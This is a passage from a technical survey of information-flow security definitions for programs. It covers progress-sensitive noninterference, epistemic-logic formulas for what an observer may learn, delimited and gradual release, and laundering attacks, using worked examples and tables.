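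Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), give the observer an additional event, which signals that the program will never output anything again. With this event the observer learns that `h` was 1, and the program violates the formula. They justify the choice by asking whether an attacker who could not recognise an endless loop would wait forever.

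Naumann objects that nobody can actually observe the absence of progress, only something like the passage of a fixed amount of time. For this program, a running clock has the same effect as the extra event, because the observer knows when the 1 is overdue. If a program can take arbitrarily long before its next output, the observer cannot use a clock to tell whether it has stopped making progress.

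For noninterference, the choice makes no difference if the program is deterministic. If the observer learns something from silence, then some other secret would have led to an output at that moment, and the observer would have learned something from that output as well. In the example, the observer learns from the 1 that `h` was 0, so the program already violates noninterference. The choice matters for a policy that protects only one of the two values, such as "G not K(h was 1)".

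An observer of outputs learns nothing from `while h do skip`, which outputs nothing for either value of `h`. To let the observer see whether the program finishes, Balliu and colleagues suggest adding a dummy output at the end. In *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security*, Moore, Askarov and Chong (2012) use an observer of intermediate power, who can tell that no more output will come but not whether the program has finished or is looping.

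### Progress knowledge

One endless loop seems to reveal at most one bit, namely whether the program hangs. That is true of a program that outputs something only when it finishes. It is false if the program produces output along the way, as Askarov and colleagues demonstrate with a program like this one:

```
for i = 0 to 3 do
  out(i);
  if i = h then (while true do skip)
```

The program counts upwards and hangs when the counter equals the secret `h`. Suppose `h` is 2 and the observer knows it lies between 0 and 3.

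| Outputs so far | Knowledge set | Secrets for which another output follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 0, 1 | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} |
| 0, 1, 2 | {2, 3} | {3} |

Each output after the first eliminates one value, since the program would have hung on that value. After printing 2, the program outputs nothing more. If the observer counts this silence as an observation, the knowledge set shrinks to {2}; otherwise it stays at {2, 3}.

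The last column of the table is the progress knowledge: the set of secrets that are consistent with the outputs so far and with there being another one, whatever its value. It is what the observer would know on hearing merely that the program had output something more. It lies between the knowledge sets before and after the next output:

knowledge before ⊇ progress knowledge ⊇ knowledge after

Progress-sensitive security requires that the next output never shrink the knowledge set. Progress-insensitive security requires only that it never shrink the set below the progress knowledge. (Askarov and colleagues use the older terms "termination-sensitive" and "termination-insensitive".) The counting program fails the progress-sensitive requirement when it outputs 1, because the set shrinks from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 3}. It passes the progress-insensitive one because {1, 2, 3} was already the progress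 knowledge. The observer learned that the counter had advanced, but learned nothing more from the value 1. The program `out(h)` fails both requirements. Every secret leads to an output, so the progress knowledge is the full set, but the output leaves only one value.

For deterministic programs, Askarov and colleagues give a simpler equivalent of the progress-insensitive version. If two runs have the same public data, the outputs of one must be an initial part of the outputs of the other. Secrets may therefore affect how many outputs a run produces, but not their values.

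Earlier definitions ignored runs that never finish and compared the final states of the rest. Askarov and colleagues point out that this is unsuitable for programs with output. It would accept a program that outputs the secret and then loops forever, since that program has no finished runs to compare.

The model of Balliu and colleagues leads to progress-sensitive noninterference by default. The observer's knowledge set shrinks whenever an output excludes a secret, whether through its value or by appearing at all. A formula that requires every secret to remain possible therefore rejects `while h do skip; out(1)`, because the output appears only when `h` is false.

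### How much a lack of progress can leak

The counting program passes several widely used checkers. Askarov and colleagues name Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, which analyse programs in versions of Java, Caml and Ada respectively. These tools check for outputs and public assignments that depend on a secret. They accept the program because its outer loop does not depend on `h`, and the branch that does contains neither an output nor an assignment.

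To measure how fast the program leaks, Askarov and colleagues ran a version of it in FlowCaml, with a second process that repeatedly checked whether the counter was still changing. The program leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz machine. They estimate that leaking a credit card number of about 50 bits at that rate would take roughly eighteen and a half days.

They also proved that no program satisfying progress-insensitive security can do fundamentally better. Everything the observer might see forms a tree that branches wherever different secrets lead to different next events. Under progress-insensitive security, only one output can come next at any node, and the only alternative is silence. A tree of height t therefore has at most t + 1 endpoints. Identifying every possible N-bit secret with certainty requires 2^N endpoints, so the observer may have to wait for 2^N − 1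 events.

They obtained a similar bound for guessing. If all N-bit secrets are equally likely, an observer who has seen t events guesses correctly with probability at most (t + 1)/2^N. For a 128-bit encryption key, the chance is still below one in 10^29 after a billion outputs, but a four-digit PIN can be revealed within 10,000. The bound also depends on the secrets being equally likely, because a malicious program could try the most popular passwords first.

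Moore and colleagues note that with concurrency the leak grows in proportion to the number of processes. Cecchetti (2025) points out in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* that if a system automatically restarts programs that hang, a program can easily leak arbitrary amounts of information over several runs.

Yet requiring progress-sensitive security everywhere is costly. The usual checks forbid loops that depend on secrets, or else forbid any public output after such a loop. This excludes harmless programs such as the following, where `low` is public:

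```
while h > 0 do h := h - low;
out(1)
```

If `low` is positive, the loop ends for every `h`, and the output reveals nothing. Moore and colleagues therefore use a termination analysis that runs alongside the program and uses only public data. If this data is not enough to determine whether the loop ends, the program stops before it can leak anything.

They also describe a more lenient version with a budget B, which allows at most B outputs to reveal something through progress. There are then at most B + 1 possible observations, so the leak is at most log2(B + 1) bits. A budget of 255, for example, limits the leak to eight bits.

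### Releasing progress on purpose

A budget limits the size of the leak but not what it is about. Bay and Askarov instead treat progress leaks as a form of declassification. The programmer marks a block of code as one whose completion may become public, and the mark needs an authority, a value that determines which secrets the release may involve:

```
tini to L with authority do
  while h > 0 do skip;
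l := 0
```

Here `L` is the public level, and only the loop is inside the block. `tini` stands for termination-insensitive noninterference. Without the block, the program would be insecure because the assignment to `l` would reveal that the loop had ended.

Their definition distinguishes three kinds of visible event. An ordinary event must not shrink the knowledge set. The end of a marked block may reveal that the program reached it, but only to the extent that reaching it depends on data the authority covers. An explicit declassification may reveal a value within its authority, but reaching the statement must reveal nothing. A program that runs an unmarked loop on a secret and then declassifies the same secret is therefore insecure, because permission to release the value does not extend to the loop.

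Bay and Askarov apply this to a third-party news widget that can read the user's favourite topic. The widget may hang while it waits for its server, so progress-sensitive security would reject it, while progress-insensitive security would let a malicious widget leak the topic through whether it hangs. They run the widget in a marked block whose authority covers the news data but not the topic. They prove that a mostly standard runtime monitor enforces the definition, and they implement the construct in Troupe, a research language. One program of about 500 lines needed the construct nine times.

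They extend the definition to time with clock knowledge, the set of secrets for which the next event comes at a particular step. It is a subset of the progress knowledge because the observer also learns when the event happened. A marked block then releases its running time as well as its completion.

The authority determines which secrets a block may leak through progress, but not who may influence the leak. Bay and Askarov left that question open, and Cecchetti addresses it using the example of a phone app that shows attractions near the user. The app's code receives the exact location, but its server may learn only the region. The app might hang because the signal is poor, which reveals a little about the location, or because the server is down, which reveals nothing. Malicious code might also hang on purpose at particular locations. Progress-sensitive security would stop the app from working,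 while progress-insensitive security would allow the attack.

Cecchetti calls a program's progress leakage-free if the visible events so far determine whether another one follows. A program that outputs its secret and then stops has this property, because only the content of the output leaks the secret. Cecchetti proves that a program satisfies progress-sensitive noninterference exactly when it satisfies the progress-insensitive version and has leakage-free progress.

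Of these two halves, finite evidence can refute only progress-insensitive noninterference. If one run outputs 3 where another outputs 5, the program violates it, whatever happens later. But however long a program goes without output, this cannot prove that it lacks leakage-free progress, because the next output might still come.

Cecchetti's condition, nonmalleable progress leakage, allows some leaks through progress but restricts who can influence them. An attacker must not influence what progress reveals, and secrets must not influence the attacker's control over progress. The definition tests for such influence by comparing four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. A type system enforces the condition by allowing a release of progress only if everyone who can influence the release may also read the information it reveals. The writer of the map code can influence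 when that code hangs but may not read the exact location, so the type system rejects code that hangs depending on the location.

Cecchetti gives a procedure that places the releases automatically, inserting as few as possible and finding a valid placement whenever one exists. The theorems are verified in the proof assistant Rocq, for a language that has no statement for declassifying ordinary data. Cecchetti expects that adding one would be straightforward but would make the proofs considerably longer.

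## Stating that nothing leaks, or only one stated fact

The strictest release policy permits no release. Noninterference expresses this policy by comparing runs of a program. Balliu and colleagues also express it as a formula about what the observer considers possible, and they prove that the same programs satisfy both versions. A small change to the formula permits the release of only one chosen fact.

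### Every secret remains possible

A program satisfies what Balliu and colleagues call output-only noninterference if any two runs that start with the same public values produce the same complete trace. The program `out(h xor l)`, where `h` is a secret bit and `l` a public one, violates this condition because, when `l = 0`, it outputs 0 for one secret and 1 for the other.

For the formula, let l stand for all the public variables together and h for all the secret ones. The formula, which the paper names ESP, is:

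for every v: if l was v, then for every u, L(l was v and h was u)

At any point, "l was v" holds for only one v, the public values with which the current run began. The rest of the formula requires that every secret u is still possible, meaning that some run that began with v and u passes through a point with the trace the observer has seen. The policy is G(ESP), which requires ESP at every point. Balliu and colleagues call this property absence of knowledge.

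The public values have to appear inside L because L also ranges over points in runs that began with other public values. Suppose `out(h xor l)` runs with `l = 0` and outputs 1. The run with `h = 0` and `l = 1` also outputs 1. The shorter formula "for every u, L(h was u)" is therefore true, even though anyone who can see that `l` is 0 can work out that `h` is 1. ESP is false, because no run that began with `l = 0` and `h = 0` outputs 1.

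Requiring that the observer never know the secret, written "G not K(h was u)" for every u, is weaker than requiring ESP. With `h` between 0 and 3, the program `out(h mod 2)` satisfies the weaker requirement, since two secrets always remain possible, but ESP is false after the output because the other two are ruled out. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill use K to state the stronger requirement that the observer never know any fact that depends on the secret, such as "h was 2" or "h was even".

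The same gap opens when there are several secrets. Balliu and colleagues give this example with two secret bits:

```
if h1 then out(not h2) else out(h2)
```

The output is false if the bits are equal and true if they differ. Afterwards `h1` and `h2` could each still be true or false, so a policy that protected each bit separately would accept the program. ESP rejects it because only two of the four combinations remain possible, and ESP requires all four.

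If all variables are secret, G(ESP) amounts to requiring that the knowledge set never shrink, which is how Balliu states noninterference in his thesis. The set contains every secret at the start of a run, so if it never shrinks, every secret remains possible.

### Why the two versions agree

Suppose a program satisfies output-only noninterference. Take any point in any run, let v be the public values with which that run began, and let u be any secret. The model contains a run for every initial store, so it contains one that began with v and u. By noninterference, this run has the same complete trace as the original. Outputs come one at a time, so at some point in the run from v and u, the trace is exactly what the observer has seen at the chosen point of the original run. The observer therefore considers u possible. Since the point and the secret were arbitrary, the program satisfies G(ESP).

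For the converse, suppose that a program satisfies G(ESP), and let A and B be two runs with the same initial public values. ESP is true at every point of A, so at each point some run with B's initial values has the same trace so far. That run must be B, because the programs of Balliu and colleagues are deterministic. Every initial part of A's trace is therefore also an initial part of B's. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows the reverse, so the two traces are equal, even if they are infinite.

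The exchange is necessary. The program `while h do skip; out(1)` violates ESP only in the run with `h = 0`. The run with `h = 1` has an empty trace, which is a prefix of every trace, so checking only that run's points would find no violation.

The proof that G(ESP) implies noninterference relies on determinism. ESP guarantees that at least one run with B's initial values matches A, while noninterference requires that all of them do, and the printed proof moves from one to the other without comment. The step is valid in a language without random choices, because each initial store has only one run. The proof that noninterference implies G(ESP) does not need determinism, so only the first implication fails for other languages.

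### Programs that make random choices

Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues (2026), in *Violet*, use an example in which a program hides a secret bit behind a random one. In the notation used here, with `rnd` returning 0 or 1 unpredictably, it is:

```
r := rnd(0, 1);
out((h + r) mod 2)
```

| Secret `h` | Random bit `r` | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

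Either output is possible with either secret, so the program satisfies G(ESP). It violates output-only noninterference because runs with the same public values produce different traces. `out(rnd(0, 1))` violates it for the same reason, though it never reads a secret. A condition that requires all runs to match therefore rejects harmless programs that make random choices.

The program above outputs the `xor` of two bits, like the program that compared `h1` with `h2`. That program failed because both of its bits were secret initial values, which ESP protects jointly. Here the program generates `r` during the run, so `h` is the only protected bit that affects the output.

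With random choices, the formula becomes a form of non-deducibility, which David Sutherland proposed in 1986. Halpern and O'Neill define it using a set of possible worlds and two views of each world, for example what the secret is and what the observer sees. No information flows between the views if every value that occurs in one occurs together with every value that occurs in the other. In the random program, the pairs of secret and output are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so every combination occurs. In `out(h)`, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, so an observer who sees 0 can rule out the secret 1. This definition gives ESP when the public values are fixed, the worlds are the points of all runs that began with those values, and the two views are the initial secret and the trace. Ascari and colleagues note that non-deducibility coincides with noninterference for deterministic systems, which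 agrees with the proof above.

The definition is symmetric, so if an observer of outputs learns nothing about the secret, then someone who knows only the secret learns nothing about the outputs. Secret variables should still be allowed to receive public data, so Halpern and O'Neill argue that the definition should protect only the relevant part of the secret party's state. ESP protects the initial secrets, so a program may execute `h := l` without violating it.

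Protecting only the initial secrets also avoids a problem with time. Halpern and O'Neill's strongest condition, total secrecy, requires that the observer never rule out any state the secret party could ever be in. Almost no system satisfies this condition, because an observer with a clock can always rule out states that occur only at other times. The initial value of a secret is the same throughout a run, so the observer cannot rule out any initial value from the time alone.

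Like the knowledge set, the formula ignores probability, which is a serious weakness when programs make random choices. If `rnd` returns 0 in 99 out of 100 runs, an observer who guesses that `h` equals the output will be right 99 times out of 100. The program still satisfies G(ESP), because `rnd` can return another value. Halpern and O'Neill call such definitions possibilistic and remark that it is easy to construct systems that satisfy them but intuitively fail to keep the secret. Their probabilistic version requires the observer to assign each fact about the secret the same probability at all points. For a deterministic program, G(ESP) already guarantees this, because all secrets lead to the same trace, so the trace cannot make any of them more likely.

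### Releasing one fact

Balliu and colleagues specify what a program may release with an expression φ over the initial values, such as "h = 0" or the average of several salaries. The program may reveal the value of φ, so if φ is "h = 0", the observer may learn whether it is true. The version that compares runs requires any two runs to have the same trace if they start with the same public values and the same value of φ. Runs that differ in φ may produce different traces.

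The idea goes back to selective dependency, which Ellis Cohen published in 1978. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, describes Cohen's approach as dividing the possible secrets into subdomains and requiring noninterference within each one. If the subdomains are the even and the odd numbers, a program may reveal only the parity of its secret.

The corresponding formula takes a set Φ of released expressions and is called ESPM(Φ):

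for every v and u: if l was v and h was u, then for every u′ that agrees with u on Φ, L(l was v and h was u′)

Here u′ agrees with u on Φ if every expression in Φ has the same value for v and u′ as for v and u. ESP requires all secrets to remain possible, whereas ESPM(Φ) requires this only of those that agree with the actual secret on Φ. These are the secrets that the policy leaves open, and the knowledge set must contain them all. A program complies if it satisfies G(ESPM(Φ)).

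Balliu and colleagues apply this to the following program:

```
if h = 0 then out(1) else out(2)
```

Let `h` be −1, 0 or 1, and compare two policies, one releasing "h = 0" and the other releasing "h ≥ 0".

| Secret `h` | Output | Knowledge set afterwards | Left open if "h = 0" is released | Left open if "h ≥ 0" is released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | {−1, 1} | {−1, 1} | {−1} |
| 0 | 1 | {0} | {0} | {0, 1} |
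| 1 | 2 | {−1, 1} | {−1, 1} | {0, 1} |

If the policy releases "h = 0", the knowledge set equals the set left open in every row, so the program complies. If it releases "h ≥ 0", the program fails for `h = 0` and `h = 1`, because these two secrets agree on the released fact but produce different outputs, 1 and 2.

Each policy releases the answer to one yes-or-no question. The program also reveals only one such answer, but it fails the second policy because the answer is to a different question. In the run with `h = 1`, the observer learns that `h` is not 0 but does not learn its sign, since −1 is still possible. ESPM does not set a total amount that the observer may learn, so a program that withholds a permitted fact cannot release an unpermitted one in its place.

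The proof that the formula is equivalent to the comparison of runs is the same as before, except that it considers only secrets that agree on φ. Agreement on φ is symmetric, so the two runs can still be exchanged. The step from "some run" to "the run" again requires determinism.

For programs with random choices, ESPM becomes a conditional form of non-deducibility. Given the public values and the values of the released expressions, every secret consistent with them must be possible with every trace consistent with them. Ascari and colleagues call this conditional independence and argue that it underlies most definitions of secure release. In one of their examples, the policy releases the remainder of the secret divided by 4, and the program outputs the secret's parity. Anyone who knows the remainder already knows the parity, so the output reveals nothing more.

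Adding an expression to Φ can only make the policy more permissive, because it can only shrink the set of secrets that agree with the actual one on everything in Φ, and only those secrets have to remain possible. Balliu and colleagues state this as a monotonicity property: if ESPM(Φ) is true at a point, then so is ESPM(Φ ∪ Ψ) for any set Ψ. If Φ is empty or contains only constant expressions, ESPM(Φ) is the same as ESP. A program that satisfies noninterference therefore complies with every policy of this kind. At the other extreme, ESPM({h}) is true at every point of every program, because the only secret that has to remain possible is the actual one, and the observer can never rule that out.

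An observer can also combine released expressions to learn other secrets. Let `h1` and `h2` be secret bits. A policy that releases `h1 xor h2` leaves each bit individually unknown, and one that releases `h1` leaves `h2` unknown. A policy that releases both expressions also releases `h2`, since only one value of `h2` fits both, but this consequence is not explicit in the formula.

Abstract noninterference, which Giacobazzi and Mastroeni introduced in 2004, also weakens the observer, who sees only a property of the final public values. Balliu and colleagues use the program `if h >= 0 then l := 2*l*h else l := 2*l*h + 1`, which is secure if the policy releases the sign of `h` and the observer sees only whether the final `l` is even or odd. To express this as a formula, they append a statement that outputs the parity of `l` and require G(ESPM) with the sign of `h` released. One variant of abstract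 noninterference also compares runs whose public inputs differ but share a property, and their claim that the formula is equivalent to this variant is too strong. A counterexample is `l := 2*l*h*h` with the sign of the result as output, a policy that releases `h` completely, and the parity of `l` as the shared property. The starting values `l = 2` and `l = −2` are both even, but with `h = 1` the results are 4 and −4, so the program violates abstract noninterference. It still satisfies the formula because ESPM compares only runs with identical public values, so the condition on parity has no effect. The formula gives the intended result if the policy classifies `l` as secret and releases its parity.

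### Laundering

Sabelfeld and Myers examine a way to abuse a permitted release. Suppose that the policy releases the average of three secret salaries. An honest program computes and outputs it:

```
out((s1 + s2 + s3) / 3)
```

A dishonest program ends with the same statement, but overwrites two of the salaries first:

```
s2 := s1;
s3 := s1;
out((s1 + s2 + s3) / 3)
```

| Initial salaries | Initial average | Honest output | Dishonest output |
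|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 100 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The two stores agree on the released expression, so the policy requires their traces to be equal. The dishonest program violates it by outputting 30 for one and 60 for the other. The formula requires the store (60, 60, 60) to remain possible after the output 30, but the output rules it out. The observer has learned the first salary, while the honest program reveals only that the three salaries add up to 180.

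This check works because the policy concerns initial values. The dishonest program outputs the average of the current contents of `s1`, `s2` and `s3`, so a checker that inspected only the output statement, or enforced a policy about current values, would accept it. Sabelfeld and Myers call such programs laundering attacks.

Their own condition, delimited release, takes the policy from the program text, where the programmer marks each expression to be released, as in `avg := declassify((s1 + s2 + s3) / 3, low)`. Here `low` stands for public, and the mark does not change what the program computes. If two initial memories agree on the public variables and on the value of every marked expression, the runs that start from them must end with the same public values. As in ESPM, the marked expressions are evaluated in the initial memory. Unlike the formula of Balliu and colleagues, delimited release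 compares final memories instead of outputs and ignores runs that never finish, so it does not detect secrets that leak through whether the program stops.

Laundering can turn the release of one bit into the release of the whole secret. In another example from Sabelfeld and Myers, a shop may learn whether the amount `h` in a customer's electronic wallet covers a price `k`. If it does, the program subtracts the price from the wallet and adds it to a public total. An attacker runs this code in a loop and chooses the prices. If the wallet contains 5, a price of 4 succeeds and leaves 1, a price of 2 fails, and a price of 1 succeeds. The total is then 5, the amount originally in the wallet. Every test has the form `h >= k`, as the policy permits, but the loop changes `h` and `k` from their initial values. Wallets containing 5 and 6 agree on `h >= k` for an initial `k` of 4 but lead to different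 totals, so the attack violates delimited release.

A programmer can also launder by accident. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that replaces `h` with its parity and then releases whether `h = 1`. The observer learns whether the secret is odd, although the marked expression suggests that they learn whether it is 1. The program fails because it treats the secrets 2 and 3 differently, even though `h = 1` is false for both. It passes if the programmer marks `parity(h)` instead, which also makes the policy describe the release accurately.

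Sabelfeld and Myers enforce delimited release with a type system that forbids a program from changing any variable in a marked expression before the release. This excludes all the attacks above, but also some harmless programs. For example, the type system rejects a program that replaces `h` with its parity and then releases `h`. This program satisfies delimited release, because the policy permits the release of the whole initial secret and the program reveals only its parity.

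Writing the policy into the code has the advantage that programmers must be explicit about what they release, but a programmer who marks too many expressions changes the policy. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that the marked expressions could instead be declared in a separate interface, and Balliu and colleagues keep Φ outside the program.

Delimited release also treats every marked expression as released, whichever parts of the program run. Take a program that publishes `h1` if a public bit is 1 and `h2` otherwise. It never reveals both, but the policy in its text allows both, and Sabelfeld and Myers note that their definition would need an extension to express "either but not both". In the epistemic logic the ordinary "or" suffices:

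G(ESPM({h1}) or ESPM({h2}))

At every point, the observer may know something about one of the secrets but must have learned nothing about the other. A program that outputs only one secret complies. A program that outputs `h1` and then `h2` fails at the second output, because the observer remembers the first.

### An assumption is not a released fact

One of the paper's own examples contains a mistake that is easy to repeat. The secret `h` is a number between 0 and a public limit `max`, and the program counts up to `h` and then on to `max`:

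```
x := 0;
while x < h do (out(x); x := x + 1);
while x < max do (out(x); x := x + 1)
```

For every `h` between 0 and `max`, the output is the sequence from 0 to `max − 1`, so the observer learns nothing. Balliu and colleagues want to use the fact that `h` is in this range, so they write a policy that releases "0 ≤ h ≤ max". They claim that the program complies because it outputs nothing if `h` is outside the range. However, running it by hand with `max = 2` shows that it does produce output for some `h` outside the range.

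| Secret `h` | In the range? | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | no | 0, 1 |
| 0 | yes | 0, 1 |
| 1 | yes | 0, 1 |
| 2 | yes | 0, 1 |
| 3 | no | 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | no | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The secrets 3 and 4 agree on the released fact, since both are outside the range, but their traces differ, so the program violates the policy. Balliu's thesis repeats the example unchanged. The theorems do not depend on the example.

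The underlying error is to treat an assumption about which secrets can occur as a fact that the program may release. The observer may learn whether a released fact is true, but the secrets for which it is false must remain indistinguishable to the observer. An assumption holds in every run the policy covers, so the observer has nothing to learn about it. *Information Transmission in Computational Systems* (Cohen, 1977) treats constraints on the initial state as assumptions that eliminate unwanted information paths. In the counting program, the secret can affect the output only when `h` exceeds `max`, and the constraint excludes those cases.

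The assumption has to appear in the formula. It is not enough to remove the runs with impossible secrets from the model, because ESP requires every value of `h` to remain possible, including 3 and 4. Even a program that does nothing would then fail, since no run with those secrets exists. If A stands for the assumption, the following version works:

for every v and u: if l was v, h was u and A is true of v and u, then for every u′ such that A is true of v and u′, L(l was v and h was u′)

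With "0 ≤ h ≤ max" as A, this is true at every point of the counting program.

Confusing the two is not equally harmful in both directions. If a program complies with a policy that releases A, it also passes the check that assumes A, because any two secrets that satisfy A agree on it. Using a release where an assumption is meant can therefore only reject acceptable programs, like the one above. The opposite mistake can hide a leak. Take this program, and suppose that the policy is meant to release whether `h` is 0:

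```
if h = 0 then out(1) else out(h)
```

As an assumption, "h = 0" leaves only one secret to consider, so the program passes trivially. The program should fail, and it does when "h = 0" is a released fact, because "h = 0" is false for both secrets 2 and 3 but they lead to different outputs.

Something outside the program must also guarantee that an assumption holds. If the counting program runs with `max = 2` and the secret `h` is 4, its last output is 3, and the observer can determine the exact value of `h`.

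## Stating where and when a release may happen

The formula G(ESPM(Φ)) sets the same limit on what the observer may learn at every step of a run. If Φ contains the text of an article, the formula allows a program to output the article before the reader has paid. A publisher needs a policy that starts strict and loosens when the program reaches a certain point in its code or when an event occurs, such as a payment.

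### Knowledge may change only at marked statements

Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Gradual Release* permits releases only at marked places in the code. In its language, `l := declassify(h)` has the same effect as `l := h` but counts as a release event. The observer sees every assignment to a public variable and the end of the program. A program satisfies gradual release if the observer's knowledge set stays the same at every visible event except release events, where it may shrink.

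This program satisfies the definition:

```
l := declassify(h != 0);
if l then l1 := declassify(h1)
```

The first line reveals whether `h` is 0. The test in the second line reveals nothing more, because `l` is public by then, and `h1` is released only through a marked statement. If the programmer drops the first line and writes `if h then l1 := declassify(h1)`, the program violates the policy. When `h` is 0, it ends without assigning anything, and an observer who sees it end learns that `h` is 0. The end of a program is not a release event, so the observer's knowledge set should not shrink there.

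Gradual release also catches a trick that delimited release misses:

```
h1 := h2;
h2 := 0;
l1 := declassify(h2);
h2 := h1;
l2 := h2
```

The marked statement publishes only a 0. The original value of `h2` leaks in the last line, which is unmarked. Delimited release accepts this program because `h2` is a marked expression and the definition does not restrict when its value is released. Gradual release rejects it because the knowledge set shrinks at the last assignment.

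The program `l := declassify(h); l := h` passes because the second assignment reveals only what the observer already knows. Several definitions of the time reject it because they test each step from newly chosen secret values, as if `h` could have changed since its release.

Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg criticise how gradual release treats endless loops in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*. Gradual release considers only runs that finish, which amounts to assuming that the observer knows from the outset that the run will finish. In one of their examples, the program sets `l` to true, then sets it to false if `h` is true and loops forever otherwise. Only runs with `h` true finish, so under this definition the observer knows the value of `h` from the start and the program counts as secure. But an observer who watches the assignments learns that `h` is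 true when the second one happens.

The main weakness of gradual release is that it does not limit what a marked statement reveals. A log-in routine should contain `match := declassify(pwd == qry)`, where `qry` is the user's guess. With a four-digit PIN, a wrong guess rules out a single value, whereas `match := declassify(pwd)` reveals the whole PIN. Both disclosures happen at a release event, so gradual release permits both. Askarov and Sabelfeld accept this as inherent in a policy about where release happens, and their type system ignores the declassified expression.

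### Limiting the place and the content together

Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, combine the two limits by recording the marked expressions released so far in each run. The definition compares two runs that start with the same public values. Their public variables must match as long as their initial secrets agree on every expression in the record. Once the record contains an expression on which the initial secrets disagree, the definition requires nothing more of that pair, so the observer may tell the runs apart. The two runs' records must also agree on whether they contain such an expression.

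Four short programs show how the definitions differ:

| Program | Delimited release | Gradual release | Localized delimited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| `l := h; l := declassify(h)` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `h1 := h2; l := declassify(h1)` | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| the five-line program above | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `l := declassify(h); l := h` | accepts | accepts | accepts |

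The new definition rejects the first program because the record is empty when `h` leaks. It rejects the laundering in the second because runs that agree on the initial `h1` can still publish different values of `h2`. It still accepts `match := declassify(pwd)`, where the whole password is openly marked for release. But a reader who finds only `declassify(pwd == qry)` in a program can now rely on the program to reveal no more about `pwd` than that comparison does.

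Localized delimited release accepts the five-line program because `h2` is in the record when the last line publishes it. Askarov and Sabelfeld defend this, arguing that the definition should prevent release before the mark and allow it at any time afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues reply that such late releases fit poorly with policies about time. If an audit log must record each release, the log entry for this program would give a time when no information escaped.

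Because the definition compares records, adding a mark can make it reject a program it accepted before. For example, a program that sets `h2` to 0 and then runs `if h1 then l := h2 else l := 0` publishes 0 whichever branch it takes. If the programmer writes `declassify(h2)` in the first branch, the program still publishes 0, but the definition now rejects it. A run that takes the first branch has `h2` in its record and a run that takes the second does not, and the two may have started with different values of `h2`. Sabelfeld and Sands had proposed as a sanity check that adding a mark should never make a secure program insecure, and Askarov and Sabelfeld concede that their definition fails it.

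Banerjee and colleagues instead add conditions to gradual release. A policy in their system has the form "flow pre P & A(e) mod x". It permits a marked assignment to the public variable `x` if the condition P is true at that moment, and the assignment may reveal at most the value of e. In their main example, a clinic sends a patient's diagnosis to an insurer. Here e is the diagnosis, so the doctor's notes stay secret. P requires that the record is the latest version, that a doctor has committed it, that the bookkeeper and the insurer's representative have valid credentials, and that the audit log already contains an entry for this release.

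Their definition, conditioned gradual release, keeps the rule that ordinary events must not shrink the knowledge set, and it also keeps runs that never end. At a marked assignment, P must be true, and the new knowledge set must still contain every secret for which some run has looked the same so far and has reached the same statement with P true and the same value of e. For the PIN, let e be `pwd == qry`. After a wrong guess, 9,999 PINs must remain possible, so `match := declassify(pwd)` fails.

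This definition uses the current value of e, so it is open to laundering. Banerjee and colleagues prevent this by forbidding assignments to any secret variable that a policy mentions. They admit that this is impractical for an electronic wallet, whose balance must change with every payment, and suggest that policies refer to values at the start of a session.

They also forbid marked statements under a secret condition, for a reason that a two-branch program makes plain:

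```
if h then l := declassify(0) else l := declassify(1)
```

If the policy permits marked assignments to `l` but releases nothing, the program satisfies the definition even though it reveals whether `h` is true. When the first branch runs, the definition requires only that secrets whose runs reach the same statement remain possible, and `h` is true in all of them.

Smith's later *Declassification predicates for controlled information release* relaxes the ban on changing a secret before releasing it. It attaches to each marked expression a predicate that relates the expression's current value to the initial secrets. Suppose a company adds a bonus of up to 10 percent to each salary and then publishes the average. If the salaries start at 30, 50 and 100, their average is 60, so the predicate requires the published value to lie between 60 and 66. The program that overwrites two salaries with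 the first publishes 30, which violates the predicate.

A range is a loose limit, though. A program could check whether the second salary exceeds 40 and, if so, raise the first by 10 percent. The published average always stays in the range, so the predicate holds, but the average also depends on a comparison that nobody meant to release.

### Flags that open during the run

Balliu and colleagues use flags to express in epistemic logic where a release may happen. For each expression e that the program may release, they add a boolean variable r_e, which is initially false. The program sets it to true where the release may begin and never resets it. The observer in their model sees only outputs, so copying a secret into a public variable needs no flag until the program outputs that variable.

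The formula connects each combination of flags to the matching instance of ESPM. For two secrets `h1` and `h2` with flags r1 and r2, it is:

G( (ESPM(∅) and not r1 and not r2)
or (ESPM({h1}) and r1 and not r2)
or (ESPM({h2}) and not r1 and r2)
or (ESPM({h1, h2}) and r1 and r2) )

The flags at any point match exactly one of the lines joined by "or", and the ESPM in that line must hold, whether or not those in other lines do. In general there is one line for every set of expressions.

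Consider this program, with both secrets equal to 0 or 1:

```
l := h1; r1 := true; out(l);
l := h2; r2 := true; out(l)
```

The table follows the run with `h1 = 1` and `h2 = 0`. Each pair gives `h1` and then `h2`.

| Point | Trace | Flags set | Secrets the policy leaves open | Knowledge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | none | all four pairs | all four pairs |
| after `r1 := true` | empty | r1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | all four pairs |
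| after the first output | 1 | r1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| after `r2 := true` | 1 | r1, r2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| after the second output | 1, 0 | r1, r2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In every row, the knowledge set contains the pairs the policy leaves open, so the program complies. Without `r1 := true`, the policy would leave all four pairs open after the first output, and the program would violate it there.

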